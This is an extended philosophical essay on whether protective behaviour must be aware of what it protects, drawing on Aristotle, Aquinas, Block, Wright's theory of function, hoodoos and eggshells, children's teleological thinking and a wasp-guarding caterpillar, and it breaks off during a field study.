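# Intentional and merely functional protection: whether purposive behaviour requires awareness of what is protected

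## What it can mean to say that one thing protects another

To protect something is to prevent or reduce damage to it. People say that paint or rock protects things as readily as they say that soldiers do, and the difference usually doesn't matter. It matters when someone asks whether the protector acted on purpose. Philosophers of biology face that question when they try to say what a shell or a thorn is for, philosophers of action when they separate what people do from what merely happens through them, and comparative psychologists when they watch a bird lure a predator off its nest. All three face the same dispute over whether purposive behaviour, meaning behaviour done for an end, requires awareness of that end.

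### Five cases

A caprock is a layer of hard rock that slows the erosion of the softer stone beneath it by rain and wind. An eggshell shields the embryo from knocks. A woman blinks when a fly heads for her eye, before she has had time to think. A plover, a bird that nests on open ground, drags a wing as though it were broken when a fox comes near. The fox follows what looks like an easy meal, and the plover flies off once the fox is far from the eggs. A human guard watches over a building at night.

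The caprock has a *protective effect*, meaning that it helps prevent or reduce damage to something, however it came to do so. On the ordinary view, this is the only sense in which the caprock protects anything. The other four also have protective effects, at least when things go well.

The eggshell also has a *function*. Protecting the embryo is what the shell is for, not just something it happens to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the example of noses, which hold up spectacles but are not for that. A part with a function can also fail to perform it, as a shell does if it cracks at a touch. A caprock that splits and slides off has only stopped having an effect. Philosophers disagree about what gives a part its function, but most current theories explain it without appealing to a mind.

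*Goal-directed behaviour* tends to reach a certain outcome from many starting points and corrects for disturbances. The plover's display qualifies if the bird changes course when the fox does and performs harder when the fox loses interest. The blink fits less well, because once a threat sets it off, it runs much the same course whether or not the fly has veered away. A mammal's regulation of its body temperature fits rather well, but nobody supposes that the mammal is trying to stay at 37 degrees. So it is an open question whether meeting this definition is enough for having a purpose.

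An *outcome representation* is an internal state that stands for the result of an action and helps to control whether the animal performs it. The plover has one if something in its brain stands for the fox being far from the nest, and the bird displays partly because of that state. The bird might also manage without one, if the sight of a fox near the nest triggered the display and a rule such as "stay a few metres ahead" guided its movements. An observer cannot tell which of these is happening from a single display, so experimenters have had to devise tests.

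An *intention* is the state of an agent who aims at something and acts to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention lists three forms of the notion, and the guard shows all three during a night shift: he intends to work again on Friday, he walks round the back with the intention of checking the windows, and he locks the gate intentionally.

These five terms don't form a hierarchy in which each includes those below it. The guard can intend to protect a building that burns down anyway, so intention can exist without protective effect. The eggshell has a function but no behaviour.

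Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean a state's being about something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention. Beliefs, hopes and fears all have intentionality, and intentions are only one kind of state that has it. The guard's fear of burglars is about burglars, but it is not an intention to do anything. Likewise, saying that the plover's perception is about the fox does not imply that the plover intends anything.

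### Two senses of awareness

The term "awareness" is at least as problematic as "purpose". Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a mongrel concept and distinguished two notions within it. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to smell smoke or have a toothache. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not insist on speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, so a plover's inability to report anything does not rule out its having them.

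Block gives an everyday example of experience that is not available to thought. You are deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill hammers outside the window, and at noon you suddenly notice it. In his view, you experienced the noise all along, but it became available to your thinking only at noon. For the reverse case, in which information is available without any experience of it, he offers imaginary examples and says he does not know whether there are any real ones.

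Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, reject the division, arguing that Block mistook two necessary conditions for two types. They propose that a conscious state must have content of a kind that could be experienced, and that other systems in the brain must have access to that content. A state that meets only one condition counts as unconscious processing. Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, replies that Block was distinguishing concepts, that his critics admit the two concepts differ, and that redefining a word cannot show that experience never occurs without access.

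Phillips seems right about the logic, but the dispute matters little for the question of purpose. Even on the view of Mudrik and colleagues, one can ask whether an animal's information about a threat is available for flexible use, and separately whether the animal experiences anything. The two questions need separate treatment because the case for an awareness requirement looks so different in each. It is fairly easy to see why acting for an end might require information about that end to be available to whatever selects the action, but much less obvious why it should also require experience.

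### Four things a protector might be aware of

A protector can be aware of the thing it protects, the threat, the fact that its act averts the threat, and the reason for protecting the thing. On an ordinary night the guard is aware of all four: the building, burglars, their tendency to stay away from an occupied lobby, and the paintings on the second floor.

Even people can easily protect something without having it in mind or knowing why it should be kept safe. A guard beside a sealed crate may have no idea why anyone wants it protected. A hospital visitor who washes her hands because a sign told her to protects the patients, perhaps without knowing that the washing has anything to do with them. The woman who blinks may see the fly without thinking of her eye. The plover must register the fox in some way, since it reacts to it. It is harder to say whether the plover has the eggs in mind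 while it displays, and harder still to say whether it understands that the display keeps them safe. A biologist can explain the display in terms of surviving offspring, but that explanation doesn't show what, if anything, the bird has in mind.

Thomas Aquinas drew some of these distinctions in the thirteenth century. In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?* he distinguishes perfect from imperfect knowledge of an end. Imperfect knowledge is merely apprehending the thing that is in fact the end. Perfect knowledge also includes knowing it *as* an end and knowing how the means relate to it. Animals, he holds, have only imperfect knowledge, which makes their acts voluntary in an imperfect way. In a companion article, *Whether intention is within the competency of irrational animals?*, he adds that animals move towards an end through instinctive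 desire and not because they think the movement will gain it. This amounts to denying that they are aware that a protective act averts the threat. He bases this conclusion on his view that ordering means to ends requires reason, which he thinks animals lack, and not on observation of animals.

A further complication is that an agent can take the thing it acts on in different ways. A plover might take what lies in its nest as its own egg, as an egg, or only as a round object in a familiar place. Philosophers say that an agent is aware of a thing, or acts on it, *under a description*. Block similarly holds that an animal with no concept of a square can still consciously experience a square without representing it as one.

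An act can also be described in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, thereby turns on the light, and thereby alerts a burglar. For Davidson, this is a single act with three descriptions, and it is intentional only under the first two. If the burglar then runs away, the person has protected the house by an intentional act without intending to protect anything.

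### Three versions of the awareness requirement

The claim that purpose requires awareness, the *awareness requirement*, comes in three versions.

1. *Awareness in the agent or a designer.* A thing, or its behaviour, has the purpose of protecting something only if the thing itself, or an agent that designed or directs it, is aware of that purpose.
2. *Awareness in the behaving thing itself.* A thing behaves for the purpose of protecting something only if that very thing is aware of that purpose. A designer's awareness is not enough.
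3. *Awareness for intention only.* A thing can behave for the purpose of protecting something without being aware of that purpose, but it intends to protect something only if it is itself aware of that purpose.

A smoke alarm has a purpose under the agent-or-designer version, because its makers knew what it was for, but not under the behaving-thing version. Anyone who holds the agent-or-designer version and does not believe in a creator has to say that the eggshell has a function but no purpose, and then explain the difference. The intention-only version requires awareness only where someone credits the protector with an intention, and leaves the shell, the blink and the plover to be judged on other grounds. Aquinas attributes the behaving-thing version to an objector in the article *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act for an end?*: a man never acts for an end unknown to him,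 many things have no knowledge of an end, and so acting for an end must belong to rational beings alone.

"Aware" can have either of its senses in all three versions, and anyone defending a version must also say what the protector has to be aware of. Awareness of the threat cannot be enough, since a bystander who does nothing has that. Requiring awareness of the reason for protecting is too strong, because it would imply that the guard beside the sealed crate is not guarding it on purpose. The most plausible requirement is that the protector be aware of the thing protected and of the fact that the act averts the threat.

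### Aristotle on leaves, spiders and swallows

The problem dates back at least to the fourth century BC, when Aristotle discussed it in book II, chapter 8 of his *Physics*. In the Hardie and Gaye translation, which MIT OpenCourseWare provides in an adapted form, he begins with a view he goes on to reject. On this view, rain does not fall in order to make the corn grow. What rises must cool, become water and come down, and the corn happens to benefit. Likewise, front teeth may come up sharp and back teeth broad by necessity, and merely happen to suit tearing and grinding. Creatures whose parts happened to fit together survived and the others perished, as the earlier philosopher Empedocles had said of his man-faced oxen. Charles Darwin, in a note reproduced by Darwin Online, saw natural selection "shadowed forth" in this passage, though he mistook the view for Aristotle's own.

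Aristotle first replies that things come about either by coincidence or for an end, and that teeth come up the same way always or nearly always, which coincidences do not. But necessity alone can produce regularity, as his opponent had argued about the rain. Soft stone outlasts its surroundings wherever hard rock covers it, and nobody concludes that the caprock is there for the stone's sake. Aristotle gives a better argument in the next chapter, using the example of a wall. Someone could try to explain a wall by saying that heavy stones naturally sink to the bottom and light wood ends up on top. He answers that the wall does need such materials, but exists "for the sake of sheltering and guarding certain things". An explanation based only on materials and how they naturally behave is enough for a caprock, but not for a wall.

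Aristotle's examples from living things carry more weight than his argument about coincidence. He says that animals other than man make things without art, inquiry or deliberation, which is why people argue about whether spiders and ants work by intelligence or by some other faculty. Yet the swallow's nest and the spider's web serve a purpose. Even plants grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment. He concludes that it is absurd to deny a purpose because we do not see the agent deliberating. "Art does not deliberate" either, he adds, and if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce the same results by nature. Nature can also go wrong, as a doctor does when he pours out the wrong dose, and Aristotle counts malformed animals as failures to reach an end.

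Three chapters earlier in the same translation, Aristotle writes that "purpose implies intelligent reflection". This probably does not contradict the later sentence. The earlier chapter discusses chance, and in it he picks out, from the actions done for the sake of something, those that involve purpose, which implies that others do not. The English word "purpose" covers both deliberate choice and being for an end, and Aristotle requires thought only for choice. D. M. Balme's translation of the later sentence avoids the word and has Aristotle speak of a thing's coming about "for the sake of something". Aristotle also says that lower animals and children are incapable of deliberate intention. Together, these passages put him close to the intention-only version.

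But it is possible to be aware of something without deliberating about it. A shipbuilder who no longer has to deliberate still knows that he is building a ship, and a swallow might, for all Aristotle says, have some awareness of the nest it is making. The spider and the swallow are therefore evidence only against requiring deliberation. The case against requiring awareness rests on the leaf, and a defender of the agent-or-designer version can reply that someone else had the fruit in mind. Plato had already described a divine craftsman who made the world, and Aquinas, who knew Aristotle's chapter, compared nature to an arrow that an archer sends to its mark. Aristotle placed the end inside the plant, as part of its nature, but did not say how it could come to be there if nobody had thought of it. Darwin showed how natural selection could produce leaves that suit their fruit without a designer.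 The question became whether such an explanation does away with purposes or accounts for them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Darwin's own contemporaries already disagreed about this.

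## Protective effects without function: the case of rocks

Aristotle needed an argument to show that leaves are for something. Hardly anyone thinks that rocks are for anything, yet one rock can protect another for thousands of years. It is surprisingly hard to explain why this protection doesn't count as a function.

### How one rock protects another

On a mesa, a flat-topped hill with steep sides, a sheet of hard rock such as basalt lies over softer rock such as mudstone. Rain falling on the top hits only the hard sheet, which wears away slowly. The soft rock erodes mainly along the sides, where it is exposed. As the sides wear back, the edge of the sheet loses its support and breaks off in blocks. The mesa gets narrower but keeps most of its height. Without the sheet, rain would wear the soft rock down from above as well.

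A hoodoo is a tall, thin column of soft rock with a harder cap. At Bryce Canyon in Utah, meltwater seeps into cracks in a wall of rock, freezes, expands by almost a tenth and widens them. This can happen more than 200 times a year, and in time the wall breaks up into separate columns. Many of the more durable ones have caps of dolomite, a magnesium-rich rock that dissolves much more slowly than the limestone below it. The cap keeps rain off the top of the column, and its weight presses down on the soft rock and makes it more resistant to erosion. The sides still wear away until the column can no longer support the cap, which falls. The bare cone that remains then erodes quickly, so over a long enough time the same column could be compared with and without its cap.

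Gravel can protect a stream bed in a similar way. The current carries off sand and small pebbles from the surface and leaves behind stones too heavy for it to move. These stones then shield the finer sediment underneath from the current. Geologists call this armouring. In a student poster, *Rolling, Rolling, Rolling Down the River*, Irby-Gill, Gabel and Tucker (2021) hypothesised that hard gravel might armour the bed of Coal Creek in Colorado when the water is low, and that the same gravel might grind away the bedrock as it travels downstream. They called for more data to test both ideas.

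Saying that a rock cap protects the column beneath it means that the column loses less rock than it would without the cap. Measurements could show this to be false. The claim doesn't imply anything about what the cap is for, or that erosion is bad for the column. If we call the erosion "damage", we mean only that the column loses material.

### Wright's formula

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright published an analysis of functions that most later theories either build on or react against. According to Wright, the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

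- *The because clause:* X is there because it does Z.
- *The consequence clause:* Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound. Both are consequences of its being there, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they throb. So pumping is the heart's function and throbbing is a side effect. Wright's formula also works for a car's windscreen-washer button, which is on the dashboard because pressing it washes the windscreen. A designer thought about the button and, if Darwin was right, nobody thought about the heart, but the formula covers both because thought isn't part of it. If the formula is correct, a thing can be for protection without anyone being aware of that.

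In *Functions*, a survey of the twenty years of debate that followed Wright's account, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright with two advances. First, Wright loosened the requirements for a functional explanation. Earlier philosophers such as Carl Hempel had wanted it to work like a deduction, so that one could infer the existence of hearts from the need to circulate blood. That inference fails because something else might have circulated the blood. Wright required only that an explanation cite something that rules out certain alternatives or makes them less probable. Second, he insisted on the difference between a function and a lucky benefit. A useful effect is a function only if it helps explain why the thing is there.

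In the case of a hoodoo's cap, Z is protecting the column. The consequence clause holds, since the cap's presence protects the column. The because clause seems to hold as well. The cap is ten metres up because the column holds it there, and the column is still standing because the cap has shielded it. Without that shielding, the column would have worn away and the cap would be lying on the ground. So the cap is up there partly because it protects the column. By Wright's relaxed standard this is a good explanation, since it rules out the obvious alternative.

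The formula therefore seems to imply that one rock has the function of protecting another. It also implies that the column has the function of supporting the cap, because the column does support it and is still there as a result.

Stream gravel does not satisfy the because clause. The coarse stones remain on the bed because they are too heavy for the current to move, and they would stay there even if they had only bedrock beneath them to shield. The formula therefore fits hoodoos but not stream gravel, although both involve rock that protects what is beneath it. Few people would say that hoodoos have purposes and stream beds don't.

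Wright's defenders could reply that the cap isn't there because of its protective effect, since it formed as part of a layer of sediment long before the column existed. This is true of the cap's origin, but "there" can also mean "still there". They can't easily give up that second meaning, because a trait may arise for one reason and survive for another. Godfrey-Smith himself defines a trait's function by the effects that have maintained it in recent natural selection.

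### A hose, a stick and a small rock

Philosophers have described several things besides hoodoos that remain in place because of their own effects and seem to have no function. Hoodoos differ from these only in that they protect something.

Boorse (1976), in *Wright on functions*, imagined a scientist who connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose that has a split in it. The scientist notices the leak, but breathes in the gas and passes out before he can repair it. The split is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the split. On Wright's formula, the split's function is therefore to release gas. This seems absurd because the split is a fault that benefits nobody.

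In an example Mark Bedau gave in the early 1990s, a stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that holds it there. The stick goes on creating the backwash because the backwash keeps it in position. Attributing a function here seems out of place because the stick is no better off against the rock than it would be further downstream. Bedau concluded that talk of purposes involves a judgement of value, which a purely causal formula leaves out.

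Godfrey-Smith describes a small rock holding up a larger one in a fast stream, an example he says he adapted from Boorse's. The current would wash the small rock away if it weren't holding up the larger one, so it is there because of what it does. The example relies on the sense that the arrangement is a coincidence, since the two rocks happened to come to rest in a position that keeps both in place.

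An effect inside a living body can also be protective without being a function. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, considers a heart whose sounds alert a doctor to a dangerous condition in time for treatment. The heart is still beating partly because it made those sounds, but it would be odd to conclude that making sounds is now one of its functions.

Bedau's diagnosis of the stick also applies to a hoodoo, even though protection sounds like a benefit, because the column has no interests for the cap to serve. If "damage" means only the loss of material, the cap does the column no more good than the backwash does the stick.

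Boorse instead defined functions as contributions to the goals of a goal-directed system. The hoodoo's cap doesn't shift to correct for rain from the side, so on this view it has no function. Grim had published similar counterexamples to Wright in 1974, but in *Further Notes on Functions* (1977) he found Boorse's account worse than Wright's. He pointed out that a crab's claws have the function of warding off aggressors even if the crab lives alone in an aquarium and will never meet one. Boorse's account bases function on what a thing actually contributes to at some time, and these claws never contribute to warding off an aggressor. They have a protective function but no protective effect, the reverse of the hoodoo's cap.

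Grim also noticed that people use the verb "function" loosely. His stuffed moose head functions as a hat rack, but holding hats isn't the function of a moose head. Similarly, one can say that the cap functions as a roof without implying that it is there to be one.

### What reproduction adds

Wright's defenders have mostly replied by making the "because" clause stricter. A 1987 dissertation, *"Why" Functions*, proposes that the clause can hold when an item has been selected, from a variety of options, for having the consequence in question. This deals with the hose quite well, since nobody chose that split over other splits, but less clearly with hoodoos. Erosion works on many columns at once, and those with hard caps outlast those without, which is, in a loose sense, selection from a variety of options.

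The philosopher Ruth Millikan sets a stronger requirement. As Godfrey-Smith summarises it, only members of a lineage can have functions, and a lineage consists of things that come from one another by reproduction or copying. A thing's function is roughly whatever its predecessors did that explains, through selection, why it exists. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* warns that "reproduction" needs a careful definition if this is to work. A rough test is whether a change in one item would reappear in the items that come from it. If a hen lays eggs with thicker shells because of a heritable mutation, her daughters may do so too. But if someone replaced the cap of one hoodoo with a harder stone, the next hoodoo along the ridge would be no different. Hoodoos stand in rows because the same weather erodes the same layers of rock, not because one hoodoo is copied from another.

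This rules out all the rocks, the stick and the split in the hose. It also rules out the life-saving heart sounds, because they kept one heart going but played no part in producing later hearts. None of this requires a mind, so reproduction can distinguish an eggshell from a caprock without any appeal to awareness.

As Godfrey-Smith notes, the stricter condition is less general than Wright's formula. A rabbit might learn to bolt at the creak of a particular gate because the creak indicates a dog. It is natural to say that some state of the rabbit's brain now has the function of indicating the dog. Wright's formula allows this, since the state has its role in the rabbit's behaviour because of what it indicates, but it is very hard to see that state as a descendant of earlier ones that did the same job. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, also considers definitions in terms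 of evolutionary history too narrow and defends one closer to Wright's. Anyone who adopts such a definition needs some other way to exclude the stick. Garson has since proposed an intermediate view, on which differences in mere persistence can sometimes give rise to functions.

Godfrey-Smith's fruit fly example shows that belonging to a lineage isn't sufficient either. Many invertebrates develop faster in the heat and end up smaller, as an inevitable result of their metabolism. Flies in dry places need to be large, because larger bodies are less likely to dry out. For one Middle Eastern population, the cool places are also the dry ones, so flies grow large where they need to. Around Puerto Rico, the dry places are the warm ones, so the same metabolism makes flies small where they most need to be large.

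This arrangement protects the Middle Eastern flies, and they belong to a lineage, but Godfrey-Smith denies that the protection is a function of their metabolism. Their bodies would respond to heat in that way whether or not it helped. He accepts that Philip Kitcher's theory, which ties functions to an organism's overall design, would probably count it as one. If a function is supposed to explain why a trait is there, Godfrey-Smith seems to be right, and the protection is a lucky effect, more like a caprock's than an eggshell's.

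### Children who give mountains a purpose

All these counterexamples rely on readers finding it absurd that a rock should be for something, but young children don't find it absurd. In *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children*, Kelemen (1999) showed photographs of animals, artefacts and natural objects to sixteen four- and five-year-olds and sixteen university students. A puppet asked what each thing, or a part of it, was for, and the experimenter had taught everyone to tell the puppet when a question was silly. Children were significantly more likely than adults to give a purpose for mountains and clouds. Their most common answers were that a mountain is for climbing and a cloud is for rain.

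Because the children might have meant only that people climb mountains, Kelemen ran a second study with 24 children of the same ages and 24 adult students. She first showed them the difference between a pencil tip, which is made for writing, and pencil shavings, which aren't made for anything even if somebody finds a use for them. The participants then heard two characters disagree about whether each object was "made for something" and pointed to the one they thought was right. Children chose "made for something" for clouds and icebergs 73% of the time, and adults 33%. For a mountain peak, the figures were 83% and 12%.

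Unlike those two studies, another that Kelemen published in 1999, *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, included protection. Adults and children aged seven to ten chose between physical and purpose-based explanations, one of which was that rocks were pointed so that animals wouldn't sit on them and smash them. *Time to get a new mountain?* (DiYanni and Kelemen, 2005) reports that seven- and eight-year-olds preferred purpose-based explanations for living and non-living things alike, including the idea that sand is grainy so that the wind won't blow it away. Ten-year-olds and adults accepted such explanations only for the features of animals. However, the experimenter supplied these explanations. The preschoolers who had to give their own talked about climbing and rain, and it is uncertain how many children would think of self-protecting rocks unprompted.

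In their own experiment, DiYanni and Kelemen asked 15 children aged five and six, 17 aged seven to nine, and 16 adults whether someone would need to fix or replace a mountain that nobody could climb any more, or wind that could no longer blow. They also asked the children about a cloud that could no longer make rain. None of the questions mentioned purposes. Two thirds of the younger children said yes to at least two of their three questions, while 81% of the adults said no to both of theirs. The children weren't just agreeing with everything, since they mostly said no when the moon had gone behind a cloud or a television had come unplugged. The groups were small, but the result suggests that young children think a mountain can fail to serve its purpose, as a vacuum cleaner can.

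DiYanni and Kelemen suspect that children fill gaps in their knowledge by treating natural things as if someone had made them. They cite a study in which children who attributed more purposes to nature also tended to believe more strongly that someone had designed it. A third experiment in Kelemen's 1999 paper fits this suggestion. Children and adults heard about an unfamiliar object or body part that was made to do one thing, or normally did it, but accidentally proved useful for another. Even when the accident kept happening, children chose the accidental use as what the thing was "for" only 20% of the time, and adults 8%. So the children distinguished a function from an accidental benefit, much as Wright did. If DiYanni and Kelemen are right, children who say that a mountain is for climbing are mistaken about where mountains come from, not about what a purpose is.

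These experiments show how readily people see purposes where there are none, which is a reason for caution when an adult interprets a plover's behaviour. Neither the experiments nor the adults' reluctance to give rocks a purpose is evidence about whether rocks have one. DiYanni and Kelemen mention a study in which adults without formal Western schooling still broadly preferred to explain nature by purposes, so the intuition behind the philosophers' counterexamples may partly come from education. It is safer to rely on what schooling teaches about how rocks form than on that intuition. Once a geologist has described the rain and the cap's hardness and weight, saying that the cap's function is to protect the column adds no information. Saying that an eggshell's function is to protect the chick adds that earlier shells held long enough for chicks to hatch, grow up and lay eggs with similar shells.

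## Biological function: how a trait can be for protection with no mind involved

The main accounts of what makes an eggshell *for* protecting an embryo disagree most about shells that fail. In the decades after the Second World War, the pesticide DDT made peregrine falcons lay eggs with such thin shells that many broke under the parent birds. Some accounts support the natural description of these shells, that they were for protecting the embryo but failed to, while others imply that the broken shells never had that function.

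### Selected effects

According to selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which its predecessors were selected. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the best-known versions in the 1980s.

Her copying test excludes arms as well as rocks. In *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, Roloff (2023) gives the example of a person's left arm, which isn't a copy of a parent's, since someone whose parents had both lost their left arms in childhood would still be born with one.

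Eggshells fail the test too, because a dent in the shell a hen hatched from won't reappear in the eggs she lays. Her genes pass it. Millikan also allows families whose members aren't copies of each other but are produced by mechanisms that share an inherited job. Hearts form such a family because similar genes build them, and eggshells do because they come from a gland in the oviduct whose job is to make them.

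Suppose that the shells in such a family are normally of a certain thickness. On Millikan's definition, a particular shell has the function of protecting its embryo if it meets three conditions:

1. *Performance:* Some of the shell's ancestors protected embryos.
2. *Correlation:* In a group that included those ancestors and some thinner shells, thickness went together with protection, partly because thickness caused protection.
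3. *Explanation:* This correlation is part of a correct explanation of why the shell exists. For example, it may have helped the genes for such shells to spread.

The correlation condition excludes flukes, such as an egg that survived a fall because it landed on moss. It also excludes some cycles that pass the copying test, such as the Earth's orbit. The Earth's position and speed this year produce its position and speed next year, and if they were different this year, they would be different next year. But nothing the orbit did caused it to prevail over other orbits.

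A falcon's thin shell meets all three conditions. It came from the usual kind of gland, although poison had interfered with the gland's work, and the shells it descended from protected embryos. So its function was to protect the embryo, even though it failed to do so. Garson explains that a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. The hoodoo's cap has no function because it belongs to no family of copies.

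This theory oddly implies that the first hard shell had no protective function, however well it protected the embryo, because no earlier shell had done so. It also can't capture what William Harvey meant when he described the heart's function in the early seventeenth century, because nobody then knew about natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Neander limits her analysis to the concept that the relevant scientists use. Millikan says she is proposing a theoretical definition, not analysing a concept. Garson agrees with her and compares the definition to the discovery that water is H2O. Their reply seems better, because Harvey could recognise a function without knowing what made it one, just as people recognised water before chemistry existed.

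### Causal roles

In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that functions explain how a larger system does something, not why a part is there. The biologist picks a capacity of the system and works out what each part contributes to it. For example, an egg can produce a chick, and the shell contributes by shielding the embryo from knocks, letting in oxygen through its pores and supplying calcium for the embryo's bones. On Cummins's account, all of these are functions of the shell relative to that capacity.

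This fits much of what biologists do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ron Amundson and George Lauder point out that palaeontologists generally can't find out how selection acted on extinct animals. They can still measure the shell of a fossil dinosaur egg and work out how much weight it would bear.

However, on this account the falcon's thin shell lacked the function of protecting the embryo because it couldn't do so, which means it didn't malfunction. Cummins accepts this result and denies that a theory of function has to make sense of malfunction. The account also assigns functions to parts that contribute to bad outcomes. Pores let in bacteria, so they have a function relative to the egg's capacity to rot. Some philosophers consider this a strength, because biologists analyse diseases this way.

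The hoodoo's cap also has a function in Cummins's sense if a geologist wants to explain the column's capacity to stay standing, but this sense doesn't imply that the cap is there for the column's benefit. Cummins could say that the analysis isn't worth giving, since he thought functional analysis most useful where simple parts combine to do something sophisticated, but that wouldn't make it false. Garson, following Neander, thinks that biologists use "function" in more than one sense, and that only one of them allows for malfunction. If so, Cummins and Millikan may be describing different things.

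### Self-maintaining organisation

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed in 2009 that a part has a function when it helps to maintain an organised system that maintains the part. A heart, for example, pumps blood around the body, and the blood brings oxygen to the heart's own cells. This explains the heart's continued existence without appealing to natural selection.

A hoodoo's cap has no function on this account, even though it protects the column that holds it up. Mossio and his colleagues also require that the system help to produce its parts and that different parts make different contributions, but a column doesn't produce its cap and can't repair it. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that the organisational approach still attributes functions too freely, and that three ways of avoiding this all fail.

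The eggshell is a harder case for this account than the hoodoo. Unlike the heart, the shell gets nothing from what it protects. The hen finishes making it before she lays the egg, and the embryo takes calcium from it and eventually breaks it open. The shell therefore benefits a different animal from the one whose body produced it.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno suggested in 2011 that a parent and its offspring can count as one system that lasts over several generations. The shell then helps to maintain a system that will produce more shells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez object that an account covering what parents give their offspring has the same structure as Wright's formula. This seems right once the system extends over generations, since a shell is now there because earlier shells protected earlier chicks.

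A thin shell makes the objection more pressing. Unlike a failing heart, it has no earlier period of success, because it breaks before it has contributed anything. To say that it malfunctioned, we have to compare it with other shells that helped the birds survive. Defenders of the organisational account can make that comparison, but it makes their explanation much more like Millikan's.

### Functions that arise within a lifetime

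Garson accepts selected-effects theory but thinks its requirement of copying is arbitrary. In his view, a trait can also get a function by lasting longer than its rivals because of something it does.

Garson's main example, adapted from the zoologist John Young, involves protection. In it, a nerve cell fires when an octopus sees a crab. One connection from this cell triggers an attack and another triggers a retreat, and at first the two are equally strong. The octopus attacks, and the crab hurts it. The pain sets off a mechanism that weakens the attack connection, so next time the octopus will probably retreat. Garson says that the retreat connection now has the function of making the octopus retreat from crabs.

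This connection did not descend from connections that made other octopuses retreat. But what it did explains why it survived, and if it later fails, we can say that it has malfunctioned. Garson argues that these are the reasons for accepting selected-effects theory, so anyone who accepts the theory for eggshells should accept his version too.

Garson's critics reply that rocks also outlast one another, since hard rocks on a beach remain after soft ones have worn away. Bourrat (2021) points out that Garson's theory then seems to imply that hardness has the function of resisting erosion.

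Garson answered that the competition must take place within a *population*, whose members affect each other's chances of lasting or reproducing. Rocks lying apart on a beach don't do this. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that waves knock together, so that the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson replied that in a population, a high proportion of the possible interactions between members must actually occur. In a row of ten rocks where each affects only its neighbours, nine of the 45 possible pairs interact.

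Roloff objects that this answer depends on the number of rocks. In a pile of three rocks that all touch, every possible interaction takes place. He also cites Brandon Conley's example of a machine that shakes a container of rocks until only the hard ones are left. Garson's definition doesn't exclude either case.

Peter Schulte tried to help Garson by requiring that members of a population compete, meaning that one lowers another's chances by improving its own. Roloff thinks this still counts too many things as one population. Predators and prey compete in this sense, but biologists don't put them in one population. The octopus's nerve connections compete with each other, but their survival also depends on the octopus's survival, which in turn depends on its rivals and their nerves. The explanation of why one connection survived only works if it compares that connection with the other one,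 and Roloff argues that none of these definitions picks out just those two.

He adds that survival explains less than reproduction does. Without copying, a trait can become more common only if others disappear. An individual also survives as a whole, with nearly all its properties, so its survival doesn't explain why it has one trait instead of another.

Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, admits that his earlier wording created problems, but still defines populations by their members' effects on each other's chances. He also adds a clause requiring the members to be of a similar type. This clause and his argument that copying is an arbitrary requirement are probably his best reply to Roloff. The clause would exclude rival species and prey, and it gives him a reason to compare the octopus's two connections only with each other. Hoodoos would have no functions as long as they don't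 affect one another. But three rocks in a pile are of a similar type, so the clause doesn't exclude them.

*Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that the clause is either arbitrary or, if read in a more principled way, lets competition between species create functions. The paper proposes that only "selection for service" should count. If this means that something survives because of what it does for a larger whole, it separates the octopus from the rocks quite well, since the octopus's brain keeps connections because they spare the animal pain, whereas hard rocks don't survive because of anything they do for the pile.

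Roloff prefers to explain the octopus within Millikan's existing theory. The octopus probably inherited a mechanism whose function is to strengthen whatever connections lead to success. When it strengthens the retreat connection, that connection gets its function from the mechanism. The same explanation would work for the rabbit that learned to bolt at the creak of a gate. It accounts for new protective habits without requiring a population of nerve connections, and it doesn't assign functions to rocks, so there seems to be little reason to give up the copying requirement.

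### A caterpillar that guards wasps

An eggshell protects the young of the species that made it, but in Brazil, caterpillars of the moth *Thyrinteina leucocerae* protect the young of a parasitic wasp. The wasp lays up to about 80 eggs in a young caterpillar, and the larvae feed inside it before breaking out through its skin and spinning cocoons nearby. The caterpillar then stops feeding, stays beside the cocoons and swings its head violently at anything that disturbs it. It dies soon after the adult wasps emerge.

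In *Parasitoid Increases Survival of Its Pupae by Inducing Hosts to Fight Predators* (2008), Grosman, Janssen and colleagues tested whether this behaviour helps the wasps. They split batches of moth eggs into two groups and exposed only one group to wasps, so any difference was unlikely to come from wasps choosing unusual caterpillars. In the laboratory, they put a predatory stinkbug on each caterpillar's twig. Of the 19 caterpillars with wasp cocoons, 17 lashed out at the bug, compared with one of the 20 that had never had wasps. The guarding caterpillars knocked the bug off or made it give up in 58% of encounters.

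In the field test, researchers fixed 118 batches of cocoons to separate guava trees and removed the guarding caterpillar from 43% of them. After three days, about twice as many pupae had died in the batches without a guard. The difference came almost entirely from predators. Other wasps that parasitise the pupae killed only about 3% of them, whether or not there was a guard.

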